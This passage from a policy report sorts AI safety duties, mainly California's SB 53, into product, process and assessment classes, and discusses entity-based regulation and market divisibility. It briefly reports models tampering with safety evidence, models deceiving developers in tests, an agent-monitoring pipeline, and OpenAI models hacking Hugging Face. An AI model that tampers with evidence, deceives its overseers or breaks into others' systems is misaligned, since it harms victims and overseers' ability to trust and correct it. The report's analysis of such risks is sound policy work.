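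These measures are recommendations for the industry. In the column for its own plans, Anthropic takes on a disclosure duty by promising that its Risk Reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendations but doesn't guarantee it, partly because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

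The next row in the policy covers models that automate research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. By then, AI may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. The policy therefore recommends that developers consider whether models have tampered with much of the key evidence.

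That advice weakens an assumption behind assessment duties, which is that the tester and the tested model are independent. A duty to test model N+1 is still an assessment duty when model N runs the test, but the result is weaker evidence. Anyone classifying such a duty should record who or what does the testing.

People can check only a small part of the work directly. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

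Anthropic warns that as models build their successors, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. It also says that well-aligned models could instead find safety methods that people have missed. There is little evidence for either outcome yet, since no model has built a successor by itself.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

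Identifying which model is inside the product boundary is harder when a developer updates the model every week, or when it keeps learning from its users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should depend less on where one model ends and another begins. They propose that it cover large AI companies and that regulators assess all of a company's risky activities together.

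They mainly object to covering a model because of the computing power used to train it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold.

Models that help build other models make the threshold even harder to apply. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient neural network design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model with less computing power than the threshold. The law could count the new model as covered because a covered model helped to create it. But it would need another rule for cases in which people did half the work, and another for the next model in the chain. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer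 such questions, but expect states to answer them differently.

One proposal would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or uses. It would also report big decisions between those regular reports, whether or not it called them new model releases.

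This would make many process rules easier to sort. A rule such as "The company must monitor its AI agents" applies whichever model is running, so nobody has to decide whether last week's update created a new model. The approach also covers dangers that no single model poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the company could connect them.

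Deciding which companies a law covers helps much less with product rules, because it doesn't determine what the law requires of those companies. The rule "a covered company's models must refuse to explain nerve agents" is still about products, and an examiner still has to know which version to test and with what level of access. For a model that changes often, the practical answer is to put a date in the product boundary, such as "the hosted model as customers received it on 1 March".

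Company-wide reporting can also leave buyers with less information. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let each developer choose how to group its models in the documents that describe how they should behave, as long as an up-to-date document covers every public model. This is convenient for the developer, but a hospital that needs details about the version it uses might find only a general document. The proposal does not prevent lawmakers from requiring more, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some rules about models to remain.

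People who prefer to regulate models or their uses have reasons to resist the proposal. Supporters of rules on uses say such rules leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models say theirs place the burden on developers and leave users free. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on uses can burden far more people, pointing to a Texas bill that might have required a small business to write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media.

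A company might also split itself up to keep each part below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, because few companies work at the frontier, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the developers that matter. They think the largest companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A refusal rule for every model on the market would at least cover the smaller developers' products, although it would do little about open-weight models whose users can train the refusals out.

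## Sorting a complete list of safety duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) regulates companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but identifies them partly by the models they train. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Section 22757.12(a) requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These touch on nearly every kind of safety practice and are few enough to sort in full.

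### Sort the practice, not the description

A developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Because the developer has to follow the framework, sorting the practices themselves is more informative than sorting only the duty to describe and publish them. Sorting only that duty would correctly give ten disclosure duties. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

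Several items contain more than one practice. Splitting them is usually best, but counting the items requires one label for each, so the table below classifies such items by the part that comes closest to changing the product. Item 10, for example, covers both "assessing" and "managing" risk, so it is classified by "managing".

The product here is a hosted model as ordinary customers receive it. The sorting is this report's own and has no official standing, since California's statute does not use these classes.

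| Item | Key words | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Process rule without product effects | It governs how the company writes its framework |
| 2 | "Defining and assessing thresholds" | Assessment duty | The company measures what the model can do |
| 3 | "Applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | Process rule with product effects | Mitigations often change the model, but the law names none that a customer could check for |
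| 4 | "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" | Assessment duty | The company must review the evidence, but the law does not dictate the decision |
| 5 | "Using third parties to assess" | Assessment duty | Outsiders examine the risks and the safeguards |
| 6 | "Revisiting and updating the frontier AI framework" | Process rule without product effects | It governs how the company maintains a document |
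| 7 | "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Process rule without product effects | Customers get the same answers however well the company guards the weights |
| 8 | "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" | Process rule with product effects | The response may be to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |
| 9 | "Instituting internal governance practices" | Process rule without product effects | The model is the same whoever oversees the work |
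| 10 | "Assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" | Process rule without product effects | The controls apply to staff, and customers never meet them |

The list contains no product attributes, two process rules with product effects, five process rules without product effects, and three assessment duties.

The list has no product attributes because of how the law is designed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

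SB 53 can still lead to product attributes, because a developer has to choose its own mitigations to satisfy item 3. For instance, Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation is a product attribute. Another developer could satisfy item 3 mainly by monitoring accounts. To find out what either company has promised its customers, someone would have to sort the duties in its framework as well as those in the statute.

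The new laws on auditing don't change the label for item 5, because an outside assessment by better auditors would be more trustworthy but still an assessment. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the bills AB 1405 and SB 813 give California a state-recognised framework for AI audits, including independent verification organisations.

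Item 8 covers less than its wording suggests, because the act defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer does not count if this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July without triggering the act's disclosure rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake.

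In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would add another process rule that doesn't affect the product, unless developers used what they found to retrain the model.

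### Sorting the list again for an open-weight model

Now suppose that the product is a weights file, as anyone could download it on the day of its release. SB 53 still applies, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying". Eight of the ten labels stay the same, and two change:

- **Item 7, weight security, no longer applies after release.** It covers only "unreleased" weights. A hosted model's weights remain unreleased for as long as the model is on sale, so the item protects them throughout.
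- **Item 8, incident response, becomes a process rule without product effects.** If an incident comes to light after release, the developer can publish a corrected file, but it can't change the copies people already have. (An incident during training could still lead to changes in the file before anyone downloads it.)

The new count is one process rule with product effects, five process rules without them, three assessment duties and one item that no longer applies. There are still no product attributes. Downloaders can examine the file far more thoroughly than customers of a hosted model can, but the statute sets no result for them to check.

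Item 3 keeps its label only because mitigations that alter the weights, such as refusal training or data filtering, still have product effects. Filters and account closures no longer count, because they don't reach people who download the weights. If a developer relied entirely on filters, item 3 would also become a process rule without product effects.

SB 1047, the vetoed earlier bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a duty that SB 53 left out. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called this technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. The duty's classification would have shifted further between hosted and open-weight models. For a hosted model, it is a process rule without product effects, since the developer only needs to be able to switch off its own servers. For an open-weight model, the developer would have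 to build a shutdown mechanism into the file, and that mechanism, if possible, would be a product attribute.

### Measuring how far two sorters disagree

Two careful people will probably not give all ten items the same labels. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of items they label alike, but even people who chose labels at random would agree on some. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

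kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two sorters agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben label each of ten practices either "product" or "process". Ana labels four of them "product" and Ben labels five. They give the same label to seven.

| | Ben: product | Ben: process | Total |
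|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: product | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ana: process | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If Ana and Ben had each assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "product" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the items and "process" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. This means their 70% agreement is only 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

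Kappa is only a rough figure for a list of ten items. If Ben changed one disputed label to match Ana's, it would rise to about 0.6.

Kappa also gives odd results when nearly every item has the same label, which is a problem for SB 53. Suppose Ana and Ben sorted the law's ten items as either "product attribute" or "anything else". If both put all ten under "anything else", chance agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. If Ben called one item a product attribute and Ana still called none, they would agree on nine of the ten items, but kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 0.9.

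It is better to use all four labels and to report the plain share of agreement alongside kappa. Suppose Ana's labels match the hosted-model table, while Ben calls item 3 a product attribute, item 4 a process rule with product effects and item 8 a process rule without such effects. They again agree on seven items, but chance agreement is now only 0.38, so kappa is about 0.52.

### What to do with disputed items

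Ana and Ben should calculate kappa before they discuss their answers, because afterwards their labels are no longer independent. They should then look for the cause of each disagreement rather than take a vote, which would produce a list but hide what they disagreed about.

They should check first that they used the same product boundary. If they did, the three disputed items need different treatment.

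On item 3, Ben classified the filter he expected a developer to use, while Ana classified the statute's wording. Ana's label is correct for the statute, though Ben's would be correct for a framework in which the developer promised to use a particular filter.

Item 4 requires a developer to review its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", but the statute leaves unclear whether a bad result must stop the release. The developer's framework may settle this. The practice is a process rule with product effects if the developer commits there to holding back a model that fails, and an assessment duty if it commits only to a review. Ana and Ben can record both labels, with the condition for each.

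Item 8 combines identifying incidents with responding to them, and splitting it removes most of the dispute. Only the response can change the product, and whether it does depends on the action the developer takes.

If the sorters still disagree, they should keep both labels and check whether their conclusion depends on which one they choose. For example, the claim that SB 53's list contains no product attributes depends on how item 3 is labeled, while the claim that weight security is a process rule doesn't depend on any of the three.

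Loose wording tends to make such disputes more common. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test models by a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and probably becoming more specific over time. If California does this, "applying mitigations" might become a list of required results, and item 3 would need to be sorted again. A sorted list should therefore give the date of the text it covers.

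### Whether a practice can differ between markets

Whether a developer will follow a practice everywhere depends on both its class and its divisibility, which is how easily the developer can follow it for one market and drop it for another.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied this question for the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. The Brussels effect is the European counterpart of the California effect. It is "de facto" when companies choose to sell the EU version of a product elsewhere, and "de jure" when other governments copy the EU's law.

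The analysis depends on where the production process has to fork, that is, where the version for one market separates from the version for the others. If the fork comes early, at a stage such as data collection or training, the developer has to do everything after it twice. A late fork comes near the end, when the developer adjusts a finished model or changes the software around it.

Tesla made a late fork when it used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI also needs only a late fork, because a company can add a sentence to the European version of its website. But a requirement that a system cope with unfamiliar situations might force the developer to train a new system.

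Early forks are expensive because developers spend most of the money on a model before it has any customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020. RAND's figure for GPT-4 was $78 million, so the case for training only one model has become much stronger.

Hosted AI models partly reverse the older prediction about product and process rules. Carmakers built one car for several markets because a second design was expensive. The developer of a hosted model can switch a filter on in one region and off in another, even though the filter is a product attribute. A rule on training data is a process rule, but it affects every copy of the model. Unless the developer trains a second model, customers everywhere get the one that meets the strictest market's rules.

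A late fork also requires the developer to know which customers the rule covers. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, since a company can usually check where a user's internet address is located, but to cost more if penalties for mistakes were high. Identifying those customers is also harder when a rule depends on nationality, as the American export controls of June 2026 did, because an internet address doesn't reveal nationality.

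Data rules can also be more divisible than they look. If a law required developers to train on local data, each market would need its own model. A developer with separate models could then more easily follow any other rule only in the market that imposed it.

Process rules without product effects vary in how likely companies are to apply them worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would often apply a new risk management system worldwide, because most of the cost is in setting it up. A study for the European Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year afterwards, which is trivial for a company large enough to fall under SB 53's framework rules. But some work, such as human review, grows with the number of customers, which gives a large company good reason to limit it to the markets that require it.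 Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report.

A risk assessment for one market can affect others. If European rules led a company to discover a fault, an American court might hold that the company should have known about the same fault in its American product. Siegmann and Anderljung think this could push companies to fix problems everywhere, although they speculate that some might separate their products to avoid it.

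Most of SB 53's ten items are hard to follow only in California. The framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for models sold only outside the state. Weight security is also hard to limit to California for a practical reason. Guarding the copy in a Californian data centre achieves little if a thief can steal the same weights from a badly guarded data centre in another state.

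### Early forecasts of a California effect

In 2022, Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* estimated how likely three kinds of Californian rule were to change what companies did elsewhere. The estimates rest on five conditions from the legal scholar Anu Bradford: a large market, a regulator able to enforce the rules, political support for strict standards, a target that can't escape the rules by moving, and a product that is hard to divide.

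Josephson gave about 80% to a rule that any model trained on Californians' personal data must have certain safety features. Developers can't reliably tell which of the text they gather from across the internet came from Californians, so they could not avoid the rule by leaving that text out. Moving the company would not avoid it either, and training a second model without Californians' data would be very expensive. California also had a new privacy agency, and its voters had recently backed stricter privacy law.

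A rule requiring safety features in any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power got only about 20%. Josephson found no sign of public demand for such rules. Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, so a company could sell a less-trained snapshot that stayed under the limit. SB 53 has since weakened the political part of this reasoning by using a computing threshold. Selling an earlier snapshot could still avoid the rule in principle, but the developer would be selling a weaker model than its competitors.

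Josephson gave risk-based rules like those in the proposed EU AI Act about 80%. This figure is not independent support for Siegmann and Anderljung's view, because Josephson took most of the reasoning from them and added that Californian and European rules would reinforce each other. The figure also covers a mix of rules. Josephson did not expect the duty to identify chatbots to spread through market pressure, because companies could meet it with one line of text. Siegmann and Anderljung thought even that duty might spread if customers came to see disclosure as a sign of trustworthiness.

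The possibility of forking weakens the estimate for training data. In Josephson's version of the rule, Californians' data determines which models the rule covers, but the required safety feature could be anything. If it were a filter on a hosted model, a developer could switch it on for California alone, whatever data the model was trained on. The 80% is more convincing for a rule about the data itself, such as a duty to remove certain material before training.

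SB 53 doesn't test these forecasts, because it requires companies to follow their own frameworks rather than build particular safety features into a model. Singer and colleagues note that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but that is a de jure effect, and Josephson was forecasting a de facto one.

Class and divisibility therefore need separate entries in any sorted list. AI safety practices fill all eight combinations:

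| Class | Easier to vary by market | Harder to vary by market |
|---|---|---|
| Product attribute | A filter on a hosted model, which the developer can switch by region | An open-weight model's resistance to retraining on dangerous text, because everyone downloads the same file |
| Process rule with product effects | Extra refusal training at the end, for one market's version | Removing dangerous papers from the training data, because a second version needs a second training run |
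| Process rule without product effects | Human review of customers' conversations, because the cost grows with the number of customers covered | Guarding the weights, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Assessment or disclosure duty | A confidential report to one regulator | A system card on a public website, which people in every market can read |
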